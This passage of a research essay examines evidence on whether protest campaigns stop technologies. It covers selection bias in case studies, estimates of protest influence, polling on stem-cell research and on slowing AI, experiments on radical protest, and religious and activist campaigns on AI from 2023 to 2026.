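Most comparisons start from technologies that somebody stopped, which makes it easy to mistake a common feature of campaigns for a cause of their success. Suppose campaigners opposed 100 technologies and stopped ten, and that eight of the ten successful campaigns and 72 of the 90 failed ones had broad coalitions. Broad and narrow campaigns would then have succeeded at the same rate, one in ten. Someone who studied only the successes would see that most had broad coalitions, but could not discover that breadth made no difference.

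Failed campaigns are also harder to find, because reporters cover a cancelled balloon flight but few people write about a petition that a ministry ignored.

### Putting numbers on influence

In the 2023 study that disputed Suleyman's pessimism about containing technology, Harrison estimated how much protest had mattered in six fields. Harrison chose fields that resembled AI in what drove their development, such as profit or military advantage, and in why people wanted restraint, such as fear of catastrophe. Each also needed a protest movement that might have had some influence.

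Harrison measured counterfactual influence as the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. If a moratorium had a 70 per cent chance with protests and a 30 per cent chance without them, the protests' influence was 40 percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stronger British emissions targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
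| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
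| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These ranges are one author's judgements. Harrison spent two to five hours researching each case except GM crops, the subject of a longer study published separately as *Go Mobilize*. Harrison acknowledged these limits, asked experts for corrections and disclosed having joined several AI protests. Another researcher could easily halve or double some of the figures.

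Even so, the estimates are more modest than the study's optimistic conclusions suggest. Their midpoints average about 24 percentage points, which implies that protest accounted for two or three of the 11 outcomes. That is low, given that the cases were chosen partly because protest might have mattered.

Harrison also concluded that activists can overcome geopolitical incentives, but gave some of the lowest estimates to decisions about nuclear weapons. Sweden's leaders, for instance, doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and wanted to spend the money on the welfare state. The higher estimate for Reagan is for a change in his rhetoric and diplomacy.

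A small difference in probability can still matter. If the arms treaties had a 20 per cent chance of being signed with the freeze campaign and a 10 per cent chance without it, the campaign doubled their chances. Since the superpowers did sign them, there would be a 50 per cent chance that they would not have signed without the campaign, assuming it never made a treaty less likely.

### Valuable technologies that people resisted

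In its "technological temptations" project, AI Impacts instead started by looking for technologies that people pursued slowly or not at all despite the large benefits they offered. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, according to AI Impacts. But researchers didn't test a COVID-19 vaccine this way until regulators had approved several based on ordinary trials. Ethics boards and medical norms held challenge trials back. Public anger over earlier experiments had helped to create those norms, but no campaign group had to intervene during the pandemic. The case is therefore better evidence for the power of professional norms than of campaigners.

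AI Impacts found several recurring causes across the cases. Social norms were strongest when enforceable rules backed them, and scientists had particular influence while a field was young. Opponents kept citing memorable disasters decades later. Regulators had reason to be cautious, because people would blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful.

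The group mainly doubted whether anyone had been strongly tempted. Society might have gained a great deal from earlier vaccines, but it was not clear that Pfizer would have earned much more from them. AI companies expect to collect a larger share of the value they create, so they have more reason to resist.

CFCs, chemicals once common in aerosols and refrigerators, damage the ozone layer. Environmental groups publicised the danger from 1974, and the United States introduced its first bans later that decade. By the time governments negotiated a treaty in 1987, the chemical company DuPont had realised that worldwide limits could create a profitable market for its substitutes, and it supported the treaty. Harrison therefore gives protest little credit for the later international rules, and points out that the most advanced AI models have no obvious substitute.

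Heninger later argued that a long pause in AI would not require a worldwide police state. In the United States, regulation held back nuclear power so much that no reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023, yet the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that this would happen might have expected the cause to be a war or an economic collapse. Heninger also argued that research does not simply move abroad when one country restricts it, because centres of innovation are hard to build.

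Selection bias barely weakens the claim that such a pause is possible, since one technology held back for decades proves it. But a list of restrained technologies can't show how likely the next attempt is to succeed. Most of Heninger's evidence also concerns pauses of about 50 years, and some of the examples are weak. The Soviet Union, for instance, signed a treaty against biological weapons and continued to develop them.

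### Campaigns against automated systems

Campaigns against algorithms provide many more cases, and some of the studies include failures. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled, paused or banned. Most helped officials with policing, detecting benefit fraud or identifying children at risk. Of the 61, 31 were already in use, 12 ended during development or after a trial, and 18 were subject to bans or moratoriums that seemed to come before any use.

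Critics or protesters outside government contributed to 26 of the 61 decisions. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. These causes overlap, because journalists often quoted campaigners, and unions or civil liberties groups brought many of the lawsuits. In nine places, city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning. But Redden and colleagues could not tell how many systems had survived similar criticism, since few governments publish a list of the systems they use.

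*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) did include algorithms that survived. It examined 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, of which 24 had succeeded and 16 had not. The cases were chosen from a range of fields because they were well documented, not sampled at random, so we can't infer that 60 per cent of such campaigns succeed.

The rate looks much lower in databases of AI controversies. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found that an organisation had abandoned a system in 91 of 2,109 entries in one database, or about 4 per cent. Outside criticism contributed to roughly half of these decisions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used a different database and found that the system had been interrupted in about 20 per cent of 1,213 incidents, most often by companies, followed by government agencies and courts.

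The two figures differ partly because Perez counted temporary halts, while Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that came back. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed testing in Pittsburgh. Both figures suggest that the famous cancellations are unusual, but neither measures how often campaigns succeed, because many of the incidents probably never provoked a campaign.

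Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems and collected 12 cases of abandoned projects. The respondents mostly blamed technical problems, a lack of resources and their organisations' priorities. Many of these projects ended before release, so they would never have appeared in a database of public controversies. The survey is small, but it suggests that public records overstate the role of outside critics in ending projects.

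*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 disputes to find out why some succeeded. Four ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that set British students' A-level grades in 2020. In all four, people had already suffered an obvious harm, everyone could see who was responsible, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt.

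They contrasted these with three campaigns that had support and publicity but did not get what they wanted. One was the 2023 open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful AI models. In all three, most of the feared harm lay in the future, and the demands threatened something the institution valued highly.

Employee activism at Google is a closer comparison. In April 2018 about 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed such victories to a shared culture and to the shortage of skilled AI researchers, whom companies could not easily replace, but warned that the researchers' power might weaken as universities trained more people and the AI community became less united.

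Google employees later protested against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, but the company kept it. According to Pi and colleagues, the contract did not allow Google to withdraw. The employees' earlier victory over Maven had a limited effect on military AI because the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

### The cases side by side

The next table includes three campaigns that failed to stop anything. Its last column is a rough judgement, because researchers have enough data to estimate leakage only for the stem-cell limits.

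| Case | Lever | Stage | Main funder | Length of halt | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem-cell limits, United States | Public funding | Early research | Government | 7½ years | High after a slump of two or three years |
| SPICE | Public funding | Planned test | Government | Permanent | Low |
| SCoPEx | Site permission | Planned test | Private donors | Permanent | Low |
| Gene splicing, Cambridge | Site permission | Early research | Government | 7 months | High |
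| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Public funding | Established research | Government | Up to 3 years | Unknown |
| GM crops, European Union | Markets and legislation | On sale | Companies | 5½ years for approvals, longer for planting | High |
| Golden Rice, Philippines | Courts | Approved for planting | Public institutes | Since April 2024 | Low |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Legislation | In use | Utilities | Since April 2023 | High, to coal and imported power |
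| Soviet nuclear tests, Semipalatinsk | Site permission | In use | Government | Since October 1989 | Low |
| Project Maven | Employee pressure on a company | In development | Government | None for the programme | Nearly complete |
| Nuclear freeze, United States | Legislation | In use | Government | None | Not applicable |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Public appeal to companies | In development | Companies | None | Not applicable |

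Because of the selection problem, we cannot conclude from these cases that early action, accidents or broad coalitions make campaigns more likely to succeed. Campaigners stopped some research at an early stage, but nobody has counted the young fields they tried and failed to stop. Accidents preceded several halts, but the same accident could change policy in one country and not in another, as Fukushima did. Harrison's advice to build broad coalitions rests mainly on successes, and Rifkin's 1983 alliance of Christian leaders was broad but achieved little.

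The most robust pattern is that campaigners win when the people who decide lose little by giving in, as Baron and Diermeier's model predicts for firms. It holds in comparisons that include failures and keep much else the same. British supermarkets had less to lose by giving up GM soya than American farmers did. Google could let one contract lapse but could not easily leave the other. Germany's nuclear exit was expensive, but the Greens' electoral strength had made it politically damaging to refuse.

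The evidence for this pattern also has a weakness, because researchers usually judge how much a concession would harm an institution after they know whether the institution made it. They may therefore judge the harm to be small because the institution conceded. An estimate written down before the dispute ended would be much better evidence.

Selection matters less for leakage, because leakage concerns only what happened after a halt. In the table, little work moved when researchers needed a scarce site or when nobody else wanted to pay for the work. Far more moved when other funders, countries or companies were ready to continue it. There are too few cases to say how reliable this pattern is.

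### Starting before the outcome is known

A better study would choose its cases from sources written before anyone knew how they would end. Researchers could take every new line of research named in a fixed set of funding announcements or scientific reviews from, say, 1970 to 2000. They would use documents from the time to record who opposed each one, what the opponents wanted and how much a concession would have cost. Other researchers, working without that information, would then record how far each technology had progressed 20 years later and how much of any blocked work had moved elsewhere.

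The sample would also need technologies that nobody opposed, since many of those stall too. If 30 per cent of the contested technologies stalled and 20 per cent of the uncontested ones did, the ten-point difference would be a first estimate of the campaigns' effect. Researchers would need about 300 technologies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, far more than any existing study of campaigns against research has covered.

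Even with this design, researchers could still misjudge campaigners' influence, because campaigners choose their targets. They may pick technologies that already look weak, which would exaggerate their influence, or those with the most powerful backers, which would hide it. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing technologies with similar costs, funders and commercial prospects.

Such a study could begin now for government algorithms. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York publish registers of the automated systems they use, and Redden and colleagues want all levels of government to do the same. If cities also kept entries for systems they had dropped, researchers could follow every system from its introduction and count the campaigns that failed.

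## Surveys and experiments on public opinion and protest

A campaign against a line of research may not need majority support, though campaigners often cite polls as proof that they have it. Theories of veto points imply that a committed minority can win if it has one powerful ally, and that a majority may get nothing if it cares little about the issue. Polling on stem cells and cloning allows a rough test of this, because pollsters asked Americans about both while politicians were deciding what to do.

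### Who opposed stem-cell research

Pew Research Center repeatedly asked Americans whether it was more important to conduct stem-cell research that might lead to new cures or to avoid destroying the potential life of embryos. The share choosing research rose from 43 per cent in March 2002 to 57 per cent in 2005, when 30 per cent chose protecting embryos, according to Pew's *Religion and Stem Cell Research*. By August 2007 the gap had narrowed, with 51 per cent choosing research and 35 per cent choosing embryos, according to Pew's *Declining Majority of Americans Favor Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2008).

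In 2007, white evangelical Protestants opposed the research by 57 per cent to 31 per cent, and 68 per cent of those who went to church weekly opposed it. Black Protestants split evenly, at 40 per cent each. Most white mainline Protestants (58 per cent) and people with no religion (68 per cent) supported it. Among Democrats, 60 per cent were in favour, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans.

The Catholic bishops had campaigned for years against embryonic stem-cell research without persuading most of their church's members. Support for the research among white Catholics rose from 43 to 61 per cent between 2002 and 2005, according to Religion News Service (2005). It was still 59 per cent in 2007, though only 46 per cent among those who attended Mass weekly. Practising Catholics followed the church more closely on abortion. Catholic News Agency's *Churchgoing Catholics strongly oppose abortion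 but divided on embryonic stem-cell research* describes a Gallup poll in which only 24 per cent of them found abortion morally acceptable, while about half disagreed with church teaching on embryo research.

The research had fewer opponents than supporters, but the opponents were less open to changing their minds. In Pew Research Center's 2002 survey of 2,002 adults, 23 per cent of opponents said they could imagine doing so, compared with 46 per cent of supporters. Highly committed white evangelicals opposed federal funding by three to one.

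This firmness mattered to President Bush. In July 2001 the political scientist John Green told Beliefnet (2001) that Bush would probably do better politically by limiting stem cell research, which would appease Catholic and evangelical activists. Before the first veto, Green predicted in Pew Research Center's *John Green Addresses Religious Dynamic in Stem Cell Politics* (2006) that a veto would strengthen Bush's support among conservative Christians, although stem cells aroused less passion than abortion or gay rights.

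### Did a minority prevail?

Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* collects answers from 2001 to 2026. The table groups people who wanted no restrictions with those who wanted looser ones, and people who wanted to keep the limit with those who wanted no funding.

| Date of poll | Policy at the time | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | Bush had just limited funding to existing lines | 60% approved, 34% disapproved |
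| May 2005 | The House was about to vote to relax the limit | 53% wanted looser rules, 43% did not |
| April 2007 | Bush was about to veto a second bill | 60% wanted looser rules, 36% did not |
| February 2009 | Obama was about to lift the limit | 52% wanted looser rules, 41% did not |
| May 2026 | The NIH had paused approval of new lines | 59% called the research morally acceptable, 29% morally wrong |

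Bush's compromise policy was popular at first, and a majority accepted it in 2001. Gallup's *Americans' Views on Stem Cell Research*, based on interviews with 1,017 adults, found that 56 per cent of those who disapproved thought the policy was not strict enough, as the bishops did, while 36 per cent thought it too strict.

A minority did prevail later. From at least October 2004, when 55 per cent wanted looser rules, the limit was stricter than most Americans preferred. In April 2007 only 31 per cent wanted Bush to veto the new bill (Gallup, 2007). He vetoed it anyway, and the limit lasted nearly two more years. But the minority needed a president who agreed with it, and it lost the policy when he left office.

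The coalition failed to get Congress to ban human cloning, even though most of the public opposed it. In Pew's 2002 survey, Americans opposed experiments in human cloning by 77 per cent to 17. Many may have been thinking of cloned babies, but Gallup also found 66 per cent against federal funding for research on stem cells from cloned human cells. The coalition did keep a funding limit that most people wanted to loosen, so its access to a veto explains these outcomes better than public opinion does.

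### How wording changed the answers

Gallup's 2001 results also varied with the source of the cells. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents supported federal funding for research on cells from adults, 55 per cent for cells from leftover embryos, 46 per cent for cells from embryos created for research and 28 per cent for cloned cells. Campaigners and scientists could both cite the poll honestly, because slightly more people opposed funding research on embryos created for the purpose (49 per cent) than supported it, but a majority supported funding research on leftover ones.

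Some people also agreed with statements that favoured opposing policies. In a poll described by Baptist Press, 53 per cent said it would be terrible if policies promoting the research led to the destruction of embryos, and 67 per cent said it would be terrible if restrictive policies delayed cures. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Offering an extra answer can also change a poll's results considerably. In May 2013, 60 per cent of Americans told Gallup that stem cell research was morally acceptable and 32 per cent that it was morally wrong. When Pew offered "not a moral issue" as a third answer that spring, 36 per cent chose it, 32 per cent said the research was acceptable and only 22 per cent said it was wrong, according to BioEdge's *Americans split on abortion, but stem cell research not an issue*.

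Wording may also explain an apparent drop in evangelical support. Heimlich (2007), in *Evangelical Support for Stem Cell Research*, reported that 44 per cent of white evangelicals supported continuing stem cell research in January, but only 31 per cent did seven months later. The later question mentioned destroying embryos, and support also fell among mainline Protestants, so evangelicals may not have changed their minds much.

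### Slowing or stopping AI

Campaigners against advanced AI already have majority support for slowing it down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation that recruits its panel by random sampling. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) also covers American adults. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm.

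The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports answers from 1,007 likely voters on opt-in online panels. The institute favours stronger oversight of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll of registered voters that December.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Answers |
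|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What AI companies should do about the pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
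| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | 64% wanted it delayed until proven safe, or never built |

Support for a ban falls from 63 per cent when the alternative is no regulation to 21 per cent when the alternative is standards, though the two questions are otherwise identical. About two-thirds of the people who chose a ban over no regulation apparently preferred standards to either. A campaign for a ban could accurately quote the first figure, and an AI company the second. Similarly, 57 per cent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative included safety rules.

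Questions that offer only agreement or disagreement tend to produce large majorities, because many people agree with whatever sounds reasonable. In the institute's survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, a smaller majority of 58 per cent opposed building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. But the questions also differ in substance, since someone could want proof of control first without opposing the technology outright.

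CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. The public is therefore closer to advocates of testing and mandatory standards than to advocates of a permanent ban, though a conditional halt is more popular than the word "ban" suggests.

### Party, religion and trust

The institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which is true of its questions about control. Democrats and Republicans were one point apart on whether companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI. But in the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March that year, found a similar gap, with 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent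 of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI.

In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Campaigners who talk about human control may therefore appeal to both parties, but could lose Republicans if their opponents shift the argument to competition with China.

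This is nearly the reverse of the stem-cell dispute, in which Republicans were the more restrictive party. If anti-abortion groups campaigned to restrict AI, their members may support them, but the groups could not count on the partisan loyalties that helped them before. Pollsters have published much less about religion and AI than about religion and stem cells, so it is hard to say whether a similarly committed religious minority exists.

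Few people trust AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in the companies' leaders, 29 per cent had not much, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Eighty-six per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But 39 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI, so voters who want tighter rules may not know whom to vote for.

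Polls conflict on whether younger or older Americans are more concerned about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 41 per cent of those under 35. The polls asked different questions, but the institute's use of an opt-in panel may also have contributed to the conflict, because such panels are often less reliable for young adults. AP-NORC's sample is the better guide where the two conflict.

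### How much voters care

People may support a policy without letting it decide their vote. In a 2023 survey, fewer than one American in 200 named AI as the most important political issue. That understates their concern, because equally few named Medicare or Social Security, and AI has since become much more prominent. In June 2026, 74 per cent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show where they rank it themselves.

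People asked about a single issue can call it important without following it closely. After Bush's speech on stem-cell research in August 2001, 78 per cent of Americans called the issue very or somewhat important, up from 62 per cent a week earlier. Yet only 12 per cent were following the debate very closely, and more people followed the disappearance of Chandra Levy, a Washington intern.

Local opposition may be a better sign of commitment. In the Annenberg survey, 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, 31 per cent strongly, and 21 per cent supported them. People may turn up to a council meeting about a building near their homes even if they would never campaign against AI research. Mousicos suggested before the November midterms that fears about AI could influence the results, but polls like these can't show whether those fears changed anyone's vote.

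### What extreme protest does to support

Ordinary polls are also poor at showing whether a message persuaded anyone. In 2001, 66 per cent of people who had watched Bush's speech approved of his policy, compared with 55 per cent of those who had not. The speech may have persuaded some viewers, but his supporters were probably more likely to watch it. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees the message.

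Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff used this method in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, they showed people accounts of protests that differed in how harmful or disruptive they were. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and the more extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, people supported a movement less when its actions were more extreme, mainly because they identified less with the activists. In five, they also supported the cause itself less. The dilemma in the title is that earlier research had found the same actions useful for getting attention and putting pressure on institutions.

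Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then asked whether a movement's extreme wing, or radical flank, harms its moderates. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the demands and tactics of another group in the movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, the moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

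The two results are compatible, because an extreme group can lose support for itself while gaining some for more moderate groups in the same movement. But the experimenters told participants clearly which group did what, whereas people who see a short news report may blame the whole movement.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study measured responses to a real protest, but the researchers could not control who heard about it, so something else may have caused both changes.

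A radical flank is less useful to people who want to stop research completely. If activists who block the entrance to an AI laboratory make a moderate group look more reasonable, legislators may adopt that group's proposal for safety testing, which would let the research continue.

### Messages about AI risk

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

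This weakens the objection that campaigning on extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. However, someone can become more worried after reading a headline and still do nothing, and their immediate reaction is weak evidence of what they will think a month later, after seeing the other side's advertisements.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of clergy as messengers on AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017), who found that briefly reminding Americans of Pope Francis made them more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. But a pope is much better known than a local pastor, and seeing an issue as moral does not commit anyone to a particular policy. The stem-cell polls are another reason for caution, since most white Catholics disagreed with the bishops even though the church's teaching was clear and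 its leaders had campaigned for years.

In a good test for AI, researchers would have a pastor, a scientist or a campaigner deliver the same message to different congregations, while some congregations heard no message. Months later, they would ask members about their attitudes and count letters to legislators, donations and attendance at meetings. They would need to randomise whole congregations, because members talk to each other, so the study would have to be much larger than a typical online experiment.

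The effect of protests on votes is harder to study, but differences in weather sometimes make it possible. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies nationwide, with similar places that stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Dry places had larger rallies, more Republican votes in the 2010 elections and representatives who voted more conservatively in Congress. This is better evidence of political influence than any change in people's survey answers minutes after they read a story. But the Tea Party could direct its supporters towards one party's candidates, which a campaign on AI cannot easily do while so many voters trust neither party.

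## Religious, conservative and other campaigns on AI, 2023 to 2026

Catholic bishops, nurses, climate activists and some of President Trump's most committed supporters have all asked for limits on AI since 2023, but they want different limits. Some want to stop companies from training more powerful systems. Others want to keep chatbots away from children or a data centre out of their town, and could get everything they ask for without slowing the most advanced research.

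### What each group wants

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, organised the two best-known open letters on AI. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that halts training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until companies can build them safely and under democratic control. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators one by one about superintelligence. Stop AI, a small group around San Francisco, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices.

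| Campaigners | Main demand | Would it stop the most advanced research? |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty halting the largest training runs | Yes, until its conditions are met |
| Future of Life Institute, ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence | Yes, at the top end |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on human-level AI | Yes |
| American Catholic bishops | Safety rules, and protection for children and workers | No |
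| Conservative populists | State regulation and less power for technology companies | Mostly no |
| Unions | A say over AI at work | Mostly no |
| Child-safety groups | Limits on chatbots for children | No |
| Opponents of data centres | No data centre nearby, or a national moratorium | Only if they block a large share of sites |

Some of these aims conflict. Construction unions generally welcome data centres because their members build them, while the largest nurses' union has joined a campaign to freeze AI. Many conservatives who distrust AI companies also distrust international treaties, which PauseAI considers essential. A data centre that ran on clean power and recycled water would satisfy many environmentalists, but not people who fear what its computers might produce.

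In autumn 2026 several of these groups protested together. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a walkout on 20 October, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer organisation Public Citizen. Most are progressive groups, and none is a church. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that protesters called for a freeze on rapid development and for more thoughtful regulation by Congress, which could easily pass such regulation without imposing a freeze.

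Hundreds of people marched in London on 5 December with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug UK, calling for AI regulation and a halt to the expansion of huge data centres (Mills 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Mills puts PauseAI's rally two weeks earlier at about 1,000 people, but the Turkish state news agency Anadolu reported hundreds in its Albanian-language article *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Both crowds were tiny compared with the one at the 1982 nuclear freeze march.

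### The pope and the AI companies

Pope Leo XIV has made AI a central subject of his papacy. He presented his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, on 25 May 2026. He had signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, according to the Vatican's record of the launch, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

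At the launch, the pope said that AI "needs to be disarmed", and that he had chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He was worried about autonomous weapons and the loss of critical thinking, according to the Catholic News Service report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Governments could do a lot to disarm AI in this sense, for example by keeping it out of weapons, without stopping companies from training more capable models.

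Pope Leo also takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. On 28 September he told journalists that the Vatican was looking for ways to keep AI from reaching a point "where it could destroy humanity". He mentioned dialogue, study and investigation, and described himself as relatively optimistic (OSV News, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026). A few days earlier, two Catholic specialists had gone further: they thought recent appeals from AI leaders for a slowdown were worth heeding (Christian, *Experts*, 2026).

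The speakers at the encyclical's launch included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He said that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence AI developers, and that they need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

Some people might see Olah's presence as capture, in which a company wins over people who ought to be judging it. Anthropic appeared beside the pope as a responsible company, and is not known to have promised anything in return. But the Vatican has been talking to technology companies for nearly a decade, in meetings called the Minerva Dialogues, and Olah invited criticism at the event. Critics who refuse to meet the companies may also know less about what they are doing.

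The American bishops' conduct gives a little more evidence. On 16 September their administrative committee met technology companies and AI specialists, and set up a task force under Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley. At the end of the meeting, more than a dozen bishops went to Congress to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and laws to protect children online, according to the bishops' conference (USCCB) statement *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bishops had sent Congress ethical principles and policy recommendations the year before, which USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* describes.

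The bishops also hope to contribute to the "moral foundation" of AI models, which requires the companies' cooperation. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist who advises the task force, is optimistic about getting that cooperation. He argues in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026) that many people at the AI companies share the church's view of humanity.

In November the bishops changed their investment guidelines to exclude companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", according to Associated Press' *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). Other Catholic institutions use the guidelines too. The wording leaves a lot to interpretation, and selling shares does not take money from the company that issued them. Catholic hospitals may have more influence as customers, since they treat more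 than one in seven American patients each day, but a hospital can only refuse to use a product that already exists.

So far this looks more like dialogue than capture, because the bishops have asked for laws that would bind the companies. Opposing a particular model or project that a friendly company wants would be stronger evidence of their independence, but they don't appear to have done so yet.

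The bishops' position on AI also differs from their position on embryo research. They opposed destroying embryos whatever the benefits, so they did not need scientists to tell them whether an experiment was acceptable. They accept AI research in principle, so they have to judge which systems are dangerous. Cantú has said of the bishops' knowledge of technology that "we don't know much", though they are learning quickly. They will have to rely on experts, and many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that build them.

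### Baptist sermons and evangelical letters

In June 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution asking leaders in government, industry and the churches to develop and regulate AI with great care. It did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two prominent evangelical supporters of President Trump, wrote to him in favour of rapidly developing AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but against autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their position is close to the Future of Life Institute's, and much closer to a limit on research than most church statements are. But Trump has mostly pursued faster development since then, so the letter does not seem to have changed his general policy.

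Some local pastors are now preaching about AI. *AI Has a God Problem*, a Wall Street Journal report (Higgins, 2026), describes a sermon in which Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, warned that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson has preached for about 50 years and says his congregation of around 150 is more anxious about AI than about war or the economy. Higgins sees a new political risk for the industry, because churches give worried people a way to organise.

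That fits Olson's account of lobbying as a by-product of other activities, since a church already has members and a meeting place. But the sermon linked AI to the end times, and someone who believes AI fulfils a biblical prophecy may be less likely to think Congress can prevent it. Churches also took years to turn opposition to abortion into a disciplined lobby with its own lawyers and scientific advisers, and evangelicals have nothing comparable on AI yet.

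### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its first letter, which asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

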